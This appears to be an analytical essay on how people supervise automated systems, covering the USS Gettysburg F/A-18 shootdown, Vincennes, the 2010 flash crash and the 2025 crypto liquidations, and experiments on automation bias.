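Shortly before 2:30 a.m. local time, USS Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18 returning from a refuelling mission. The crew had mistaken the aircraft for a Houthi cruise missile. The two airmen saw the SM-2 turn towards them and ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered both.

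About a minute later Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind before falling into the sea. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

### The sensors that had stopped helping

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the jets as friendly, but both had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 is a network that aircraft and ships use to share information, including each aircraft's own position and identity.

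Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shootdown. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, IFF had worse problems, which came and went. Sometimes the display was out of date, and sometimes the replies did not match tracks shared with other ships. The crew on duty during the shootdown did not know IFF had failed, because people who knew about the problems had not reported them properly.

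Other sources of information were also weak. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

"Unknown" meant that the crew lacked an identification, but they treated the jets as hostile. How much a missing IFF reply should count depends on whether IFF works. Suppose that other evidence makes a track equally likely to be an enemy missile or a friendly jet, and that missiles never send a friendly reply:

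| Condition of IFF | Friendly jets that show no reply | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 98% |
| Failing half the time | 50% | 67% |
| Failed completely | 100% | 50% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they show why the crew needed to know about the fault. Silence is strong evidence of a missile only if IFF is working. If it has failed, the crew are left with the even odds they started with. The crew also believed that every friendly jet had landed, which seemed to rule out the only innocent explanation for an unidentified aircraft.

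On Gettysburg, an empty IFF field could mean either that an aircraft had not answered or that the equipment could not receive its answer, so it was a less clear warning than an empty field would have been for Citigroup's trader. A useful display would distinguish the two by showing when IFF was unavailable. Crews could also test IFF at the start of each watch by querying an aircraft they recognised, such as their own helicopter. That would catch a complete failure but might miss an intermittent one, so each watch would still need to tell the next about recent faults.

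### Five minutes without an order

A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's legal adviser had already noticed friendly symbols where the display had earlier shown an enemy missile. But the group's battle watch captain, the officer supervising operations, took almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement to order Gettysburg to hold or cease fire.

Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so even an order after two minutes would have come too late to prevent the second launch. The long delay mainly left the third jet and any others in danger. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. He would have had less than a minute to recognise the mistake and get an order through, and TWZ reports that the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire at the time.

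Practice together might have made such a quick response more likely. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One official complained that the group had never spent long enough at sea together to find out what did not work and try something else. The ship rejoined Truman in the Red Sea only days before the accident, so its crew had little time to learn how the carrier was bringing its aircraft back or which equipment the other crews could rely on.

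### The captain and the software

The investigation blamed Hodges most. It found that his decision to fire was imprudent and "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain a clear one. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. It has not published what other penalties it imposed.

The strike group had enough information to identify the jets, and Hodges could have learned how unreliable his equipment was, but his crew did not give him a correct picture of the situation when he needed it. Investigators concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

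U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three contributing causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

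The summary omits a technical fault that also affected other ships. At the December 2025 briefing, a Navy officer said the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. Officials told TWZ that since the accident the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had introduced 15 training initiatives. The sum covers Aegis faults in general, and the officer said the repairs were still under way.

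Better training on Gettysburg alone would have left the same software fault on other ships. Correcting the software would not have been enough either, because equipment can fail for other reasons and the crew needed to know when it had. The Navy was therefore right to pay for both. The public evidence does not show how well either has worked.

### Why less trust would not have saved Flight 655

Telling crews to trust their machines less could have helped on Gettysburg but made the central error on Vincennes worse. Gettysburg's crew believed that Link 16 and IFF were working. If they had doubted this, they might have called the carrier to ask whether any jets were still in the air. The Vincennes crew had an accurate altitude on their consoles but believed a colleague instead. With less trust in the system, they would have had even less reason to check his report against it.

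The Vincennes crew trusted the IFF unit too much when it displayed a military code, and the main Aegis track too little when it showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Telling them to trust machines more, or less, would have corrected one mistake and encouraged the other.

Even if the crew had trusted the data completely, a captain determined to take no chances could still have fired on Flight 655. Correct data would have weakened the case for firing, but the aircraft was approaching from an Iranian military airfield during a battle and did not answer the radio. The Navy's instructions also warned that a suicide attacker might fly normally until the last moment.

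Crews need to ask where a claim came from and whether its source is working. If someone on Vincennes had asked which display showed a descent, a crew member would have checked a console and seen the altitude rising. If someone on Gettysburg had asked when IFF last identified a friendly aircraft correctly, the crew might have discovered the fault. Both questions take only a few seconds, but crews have to practise them before a battle, and a captain has to be willing to hold fire while somebody finds the answer.

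## How trading programs amplified one another in the 2010 flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Many firms' programs were following their owners' rules and reacting to one another. Investigators found no mistyped order behind the crash, whereas the accidents at Knight Capital and Citigroup each began with one person's slip.

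Suppose two online shops sell the same book. One shop's program always charges 27 per cent more than its rival, and the other's always charges 0.2 per cent less. Each time both programs update, the price rises by about 27 per cent, so a $20 book costs about $214 after ten rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a rival whose price stayed fixed, so an engineer who tested only one program would miss the problem, which comes from how the two rules combine.

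### The afternoon of 6 May

The official reconstruction of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC. The CFTC regulates futures markets in the United States, and the SEC regulates share markets. The agencies' commissioners expressed no view on the report's findings.

Traders were already nervous, which Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, blamed on worsening economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, according to his *Crash Cart* (2010), sellers were having difficulty finding buyers.

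At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company owned a large portfolio of shares, and selling E-Minis would offset part of its losses if share prices fell. Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. The firm confirmed only that it had been active in the market that day, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

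The company used an execution algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The CFTC and SEC staff noted that the company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

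With a volume target, the program sells slowly in a quiet market and faster in a busy one. At the average volume of the three previous days, about 5,900 E-Minis a minute, it would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in roughly two hours and 20 minutes. The target is less cautious than it looks, because heavy trading does not always mean that many people want to buy. The same contract can change hands several times in a few seconds, and each trade adds to the volume.

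High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and try not to hold much at any time, were among the first to buy what the program sold. They soon started selling again, often to one another. According to CFTC and SEC staff, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before trading paused but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders in the E-Mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. At its average pace so far, the program alone could have filled them in about 24 seconds.

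The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points either way. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

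The recovery suggests that enough people were willing to buy, but not as fast as the programs were selling. Five seconds is long enough for programs to send new orders and for a trader already watching the screen to decide that the price is too low, but too short for a fund manager to reconsider an investment.

### From futures to single shares

By then, traders who specialise in price differences between markets had spread the selling. When the E-Mini became cheaper than the shares behind it, they bought E-Minis and sold either those shares or SPY, a fund that holds all of them. Such trades normally keep the prices in line, but on 6 May they moved the selling from the E-Mini to the stock market.

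Many firms that usually stood ready to buy shares had programs that paused trading when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were right. This was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, some shares had hardly any buyers left. The fall in prices also triggered small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level.

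Some of these orders met "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or to sell at an absurdly high price. Market makers posted these quotes because the rules required them to quote a price continuously, even when they did not want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, and regulators introduced circuit breakers for single shares.

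### How a volume target can speed itself up

A small model illustrates how resale could make the fund company's program sell faster, but it does not estimate what happened on the day of the crash.

Let s be the number of contracts the program sells each minute, and p the share of everyone else's trading that it aims to match. Let O be the number of contracts other people would have traded anyway. Each contract the program sells causes k contracts of resale, as fast traders pass it on. The program's selling rate is then:

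s = p(O + ks)

Collecting the terms in s gives:

s = pO ÷ (1 − pk)

In the table, p is 0.09 and O is 6,000 contracts a minute, close to the average for the three days before the crash.

| Contracts of resale for each one sold (k) | Program's sales per minute (s) | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 139 minutes |
| 2 | 659 | 114 minutes |
| 5 | 982 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 1,929 | 39 minutes |
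| 10 | 5,400 | 14 minutes |
| 11 | 54,000 | 1.4 minutes |

The rate rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from no resale to five contracts does not quite double it, but going from eight to ten nearly triples it. When k reaches 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11.1, the formula has no solution, because each contract sold creates enough extra volume for the program to sell at least one more.

The program would approach these rates gradually because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume. With k at 8, it would sell 540 contracts in the first minute, then 929, 1,209 and 1,410 in the next three, and eventually approach 1,929 per minute. Someone watching the first few minutes would see sales rise steadily, with no obvious point at which to intervene.

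In the model, the program finishes in 20 minutes, as the real one did, only if k is about 9.5. But trading was unusually heavy that day for other reasons, and more than 6,000 contracts a minute would have changed hands anyway. Without resale, the program could still have finished in 20 minutes if others had traded about 41,700 contracts a minute. Total volume alone therefore does not show how much of the speed came from feedback.

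The model also doesn't include prices. A falling price should slow a crash by attracting buyers, but it can also speed it up by triggering stop-loss orders and making firms withdraw. In the model, k is constant, but traders who have bought as much as they want may resell faster or stop buying. A limit on price or on contracts per minute would have broken the loop for any value of k.

### Whether the fund company caused the crash

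The official account puts most weight on the fund company's choice of a program that ignored price and time. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected the day after the report came out. It described the sale as a legitimate hedge of a $75 billion portfolio, and the 9 per cent target as a way of adapting to the market. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. The seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising.

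CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures are consistent with the official ones. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, it sold the other 40,000 afterwards. Its share of trading was probably below 9 per cent in the minutes when prices fell fastest, because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume, which was lower.

The program's 1.3 per cent share of total volume is a poor measure of its influence. If fast traders pass one contract among themselves ten times, they add ten contracts to the volume without taking any off the market. A better comparison is with the gap between what investors sold to reduce their holdings and what others bought to keep. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, puts this gap at 33,944 contracts during the fall. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, roughly the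 whole gap. Others might have sold more if the fund company had sold less, but the program clearly mattered much more than its share of volume suggests.

CME Group's last point is harder to answer. The program followed the same rule before and after the pause, but the price fell before it and rose afterwards. If the program's selling caused the crash, it did so only because buyers were scarce. The fund company's staff chose the rule, but they did not create the shortage of buyers and may not have known how severe it was.

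The exchange operator CME Group (2015) claimed that regulators shared its conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official report, which traced the first collapse to a sale in that market.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including which account was on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for about 34 per cent of trading volume on the three earlier days.

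The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the other intermediaries never held more than 1,500. Their owners had evidently chosen to keep their risks small, which is prudent for a firm that relies on tiny profits per trade, but together the two groups could therefore hold less than a tenth of the fund company's sale.

The researchers then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. They found that this relationship changed significantly during the fall for the slower intermediaries, but not for high-frequency traders. These data therefore give little support to the popular idea that the fastest programs panicked or went wrong.

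The fast traders may still have contributed to the crash. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply. A program that always sells once its holdings reach a limit can make a crash worse, even if the same behaviour is harmless on ordinary days. Tests on ordinary days would not reveal this brittleness.

The paper also found that on normal days the high-frequency traders often took the last contracts offered at a price just before it moved. They accounted for about 58 per cent of such buying before a rise, against 34 per cent in general. The paper compares this to "sniping", or trading on a slower firm's price before that firm can update it. Such traders trade a lot, but a large seller cannot rely on them to hold what it sells.

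The human choices here are the limits firms set on their own holdings and the exchange's decision not to have official market makers in the E-Mini market with a duty to keep buying. That duty might have helped a little, but the stub quotes in the share market suggest that firms can meet it by quoting prices at which they do not expect to trade.

CFTC and SEC staff used an early version of the study when they wrote their report, and some of its authors had worked for the CFTC, so the study does not independently confirm the official account. Its data are better than those of outside researchers, but they cover only completed trades, not withdrawn orders.

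### Orders meant to be cancelled

The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis alone from London, of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. A large number of sell orders suggests that the price will fall. Many people and programs sell when they see such an imbalance, and the spoofer can then buy at a lower price.

Sarao had programmers adapt an ordinary trading platform so that he could switch the method on with a mouse click. The program placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three or four price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, on average within half a second. This kept the orders close enough for other traders to see but far enough from the best offer that almost nobody could buy from them.

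He admitted the findings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). On 6 May his program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. For about the last two hours, its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-Mini market. When he cancelled them, they totalled 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the buy orders. He also placed other false orders by hand until 2:45.

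The court found that he had "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance", which is a weaker claim than saying he caused the crash. The timing supports the weaker claim, because he switched off the main program about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began, and cancelling sell orders should have eased the pressure. His earlier orders could still have made the market more fragile by driving buyers away. But the CFTC alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days over five years, and there was no flash crash on the other days.

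The court ordered Sarao to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a $25.7 million penalty, and the CFTC reported that he was banned from trading for life. In 2020 the judge in his criminal case sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in finding other cheats. The Los Angeles Times wrote that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020), and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

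Unlike the fund company and the fast traders, Sarao meant to mislead, but he still depended on other people's programs treating visible orders as genuine offers to trade. The programs' designers had made an assumption that was reasonable for most orders, and Sarao found a way to exploit it. Scharre saw this danger in any field with opponents.

### Separate markets with separate rules

Other researchers put more weight on how regulators and exchanges had organised trading. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Ananth Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds whose prices fell to stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was split among many venues. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down, so buyers in one market could not make up for the shortage of buyers in the other.

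CME Group made a similar complaint about the share markets. The E-Mini traded on one exchange, which could pause all trading in it at once, whereas shares traded on many venues with different rules. CME Group asked regulators to adopt common price limits and abolish stub quotes. The complaint suited CME Group because it placed the fault with other exchanges, but the pattern of damage partly supports it. Futures trading recovered soon after the pause, while some shares kept falling.

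Fragmentation explains why some shares fell to a penny better than it explains the earlier fall in the E-Mini, which trades on only one exchange. The official account and the study of fast traders deal mainly with the E-Mini's fall. A choice of selling rule could have started the crash and a choice of market rules could have spread it, so evidence for one account often does not rule out the other.

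Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund company's program never used orders that traded immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its price instead of pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's own trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Their evidence is more direct, so the program probably pushed the price down at least some of the time.

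David Easley and colleagues measured how one-sided trading was in the hours before the sale. Their measure rises when intermediaries are likely to lose money to better-informed traders, and they found abnormal levels well before 2:32 p.m. If they are right, the market was fragile before the fund company's staff started their program. Any large sale that afternoon would then have been more likely to cause a crash, but using a program with no price limit would also have been a worse choice.

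### Forced sales in crypto markets in October 2025

A more recent example occurred on crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025, when President Donald Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to a low of around $105,000. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. CoinGlass thought the true total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one forced closure a second.

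The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the money people lost. Many traders had borrowed heavily. A customer who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent. The exchange's program sells the position shortly before that point, a step called liquidation, so that the exchange does not have to cover further losses.

Each forced sale can push the price low enough to trigger another. If every dollar of forced sales causes r dollars more, the total is:

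first sales ÷ (1 − r)

Total sales are twice the first sales when r is 0.5 and ten times the first sales when r is 0.9. This model has the same form as the volume model, except that the exchanges' own safety programs do the selling.

The prices Binance used to value collateral made the turmoil worse for some customers. Binance accepted other tokens as collateral, including USDe, which its issuer designed to stay close to a dollar. During the turmoil, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other large markets. Binance valued the collateral at the price on its own exchange, so $10,000 of USDe counted as only $6,500. Binance's program then liquidated customers whose collateral would have been sufficient at the price elsewhere.

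Binance said it had paid about $283 million to compensate customers who had used USDe and two other affected tokens as collateral. It denied that these tokens had started the crash, saying the wider market reached its low about 15 minutes before they lost their normal value. If its times are right, the feed cannot have caused the main fall, but it could still have caused liquidations afterwards.

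Exchanges also closed winning positions. In a futures contract, one customer's gain is another's loss, so if a losing customer runs out of money, someone has to cover the shortfall. The exchange first tries to sell that customer's position, then draws on a reserve fund. If neither is enough, its program closes the positions of customers on the winning side, a step traders call auto-deleveraging.

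This protects the exchange but can undo a customer's precautions. Suppose a trader owns $100,000 of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, the trader keeps the profit so far but has no protection against the rest of the fall. The trader may then sensibly sell the bitcoin at once, which adds to the selling.

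Hyperliquid, an exchange that CoinGlass said accounted for more than $10 billion of the liquidations, defended the practice. Its founder, Jeff Yan, said the platform had stayed open throughout and finished without bad debts. That is an achievement for an exchange, but it does not show the effect on customers who lost their hedges or on prices elsewhere.

People had chosen how much customers could borrow, which tokens they could pledge as collateral and where the prices of those tokens came from. After the crash, Binance added a minimum price for USDe to its price calculation. This would prevent a repeat if USDe's price fell on one exchange for a few minutes. But if the token really lost its value, Binance's program would keep treating it as good collateral until somebody removed the minimum.

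## What experiments show about people who supervise machines

Psychologists have studied how often people trust a machine too much by having them supervise one in tasks simpler than missile defence or trading. The researchers choose when the machine fails and count how many failures people catch. Accident reports alone cannot show how often supervisors trust a machine too much, because nobody can rerun a shootdown with another crew or with the computer switched off.

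### Watching for failures

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on vigilance, after wartime radar operators had missed targets late in their watches. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is based on work of this kind.

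People who supervise automation usually have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had a single task. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three simultaneous tasks in a simulated flight. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, a program watched four gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

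Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the program caught the same number in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups performed about equally in the first block. After four blocks, people with the variable program were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the steady program still caught few.

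To the researchers' surprise, whether the steady program caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. People who had to step in seven times every ten minutes seemed to grow as inattentive as those who had to step in twice. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the program off. The people who had used the steady program improved but never caught up with the other group.

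Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same gap after about 20 minutes in two experiments with a total of 40 people. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the program was steady or variable. The misses therefore came mainly from how people divided their attention. The experimenters were partly responsible for this, because they told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, according to the 1992 report. Employers also divide a supervisor's attention when they assign other duties, as Citigroup did with the desk that covered its trading alerts.

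### An aid that helps most of the time

A supervisor can make two kinds of error with an automated aid. In an omission error, the supervisor misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, the supervisor follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on how people respond when an automated aid fails. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and had to press the right button for each. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent for six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

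Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The middle row below is Skitka's figures for the last row minus those for the first.

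| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the net gain would have disappeared once that aid failed on about a fifth of events.

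The summary of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) says that people without an automated aid outperformed those who had one, and Aviation Today (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. The summary's claim is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all 100 events combined. That total counts every event equally. An airline might accept a few missed gauge readings in return for a better average, but a missile battery can't weigh errors this way, because one of them could mean shooting down a friendly aircraft.

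The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, yet they still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Lowering operators' opinion of a machine may therefore do little to change how they use it.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found a similar trade-off. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people tended to cope worse when the machine failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. Patriot's software does both, since it picks targets. Aegis on Vincennes mostly supplied information, and its crew made a different kind of error.

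### Advice with an AI label

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

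Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, about 20 per cent changed their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet know its limits.

The curve combines responses to good and bad advice, so it shows who changes an answer but not whether they are wrong to do so. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is close to guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a recommendation.

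*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined responses to good and bad AI advice separately. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, the rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group.

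The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6 per cent). The stated level of testing made little difference to the public's answers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test three years after the public did, when more people had used AI. The model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of the kind of person West Point admits.

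Both experiments used prepared answers that were merely labelled as coming from an AI. A current AI model can also explain its answers and respond to questions. This might make its mistakes more persuasive or easier to spot, but these experiments do not show which.

### Rejecting a better machine

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice.

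Their own counts cast doubt on these percentages. They write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But each of the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, so the number before any selection should be about:

702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

The paper reports 1,592 cases. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, counting only the cases where the AI contradicted the person should have left about half as many. The totals therefore seem to include people who were right at first, saw the AI agree and kept their answer, although they had rejected no advice. The result on wrong advice does not have this problem, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

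Kahn and colleagues also cite Flight 655 as a case of aversion, writing that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. That overstates what Aegis could do, but the crew did disregard its correct data, so the case is still an example of aversion, though a weaker one.

Distrust is still a danger. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less after they have seen it fail, even if it is normally highly reliable. A crew that has just had a false alarm may therefore be slow to believe a real one.

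### What a human check adds

Suppose a machine makes one wrong decision in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 90 per cent of the errors. One error in ten gets through:

1/1,000 × 0.10 = 1/10,000

The check has made the system ten times safer. But the students in Skitka's experiment resisted only about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions. For a supervisor who catches 33 per cent:

1/1,000 × 0.67 ≈ 1/1,500

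Now the check removes only a third of the errors. It can even do harm if the supervisor sometimes overrules the machine when it is right:

| Machine errors caught | Correct decisions overruled | Wrong decisions left per million |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | 1,000 |
| 90% | None | 100 |
| 33% | None | 670 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,099 |
| 33% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,669 |

In the fourth row, a supervisor who catches nine errors in ten still leaves slightly more wrong decisions than the machine would make alone. The machine is right so often that even a small rate of mistaken vetoes adds more errors than the supervisor catches. Such a supervisor may still be worth having if a mistaken veto does less harm than a missed error. For example, holding up a sound trade for a minute usually costs much less than letting a disastrous one through.

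The calculation so far assumes that the supervisor could detect any error by paying attention. But someone who sees only the machine's own data cannot detect errors caused by bad data. Suppose half the machine's errors come from bad data and the other half from bad reasoning about good data. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the reasoning errors and none of the data errors catches 45 per cent overall, which leaves 550 wrong decisions per million instead of 100. If bad data cause four-fifths of the errors, 820 remain.

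Greater alertness does not help supervisors catch errors caused by data faults they cannot see. If a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions per million, half of them visible errors and half caused by such faults, a supervisor who catches every visible error would still leave 500. A supervisor who catches only 90 per cent of the visible errors, but has a separate source that exposes half the data faults, would leave 300.

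A second person at the same screen may add little for the same reason. If two people each caught a third of the errors independently, together they would catch about 56 per cent. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automated aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions.

### From students to trained crews

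*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts show both inattention and automation bias, and that simple practice does not cure the inattention. These problems are therefore not limited to students, who have little practice at these tasks and nothing at stake.

Airline pilots are a closer match for military crews. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, some recalled signs that they had expected but that had never appeared. An operator on Vincennes similarly recalled that an airliner had been descending when it had been climbing.

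The evidence on Patriot comes from interviews. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest of the eight.

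This ranking measures what crews worry about rather than what they do, so it need not contradict Hawley. People who accept a computer's recommendations without much thought may not notice that they do so. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, were more concerned about automation bias than the others, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. Poor understanding of the system can also cause misplaced trust, because an operator who doesn't know how the computer classifies a track can't tell when to doubt it.

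Real failures are also much rarer than those in the laboratory. Participants in Parasuraman's experiment had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and a crew sees ten decisions a day, the crew will see an error about once every 100 days. Trained crews have more skill than students, but they may still catch a smaller share of failures than the laboratory results suggest. The experiments are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. None of them tested traders, but staff on a busy trading desk, like participants in the flight simulation, must watch a program while doing something else.

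### Remedies that researchers have tested

In Parasuraman's experiments, people stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, also found across several studies that people made more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Instructors could apply this in simulators, without making the missile system itself less reliable, by adding false tracks and wrong classifications at varying rates. They would need to include plenty of correct warnings too, or crews might learn to reject every warning.

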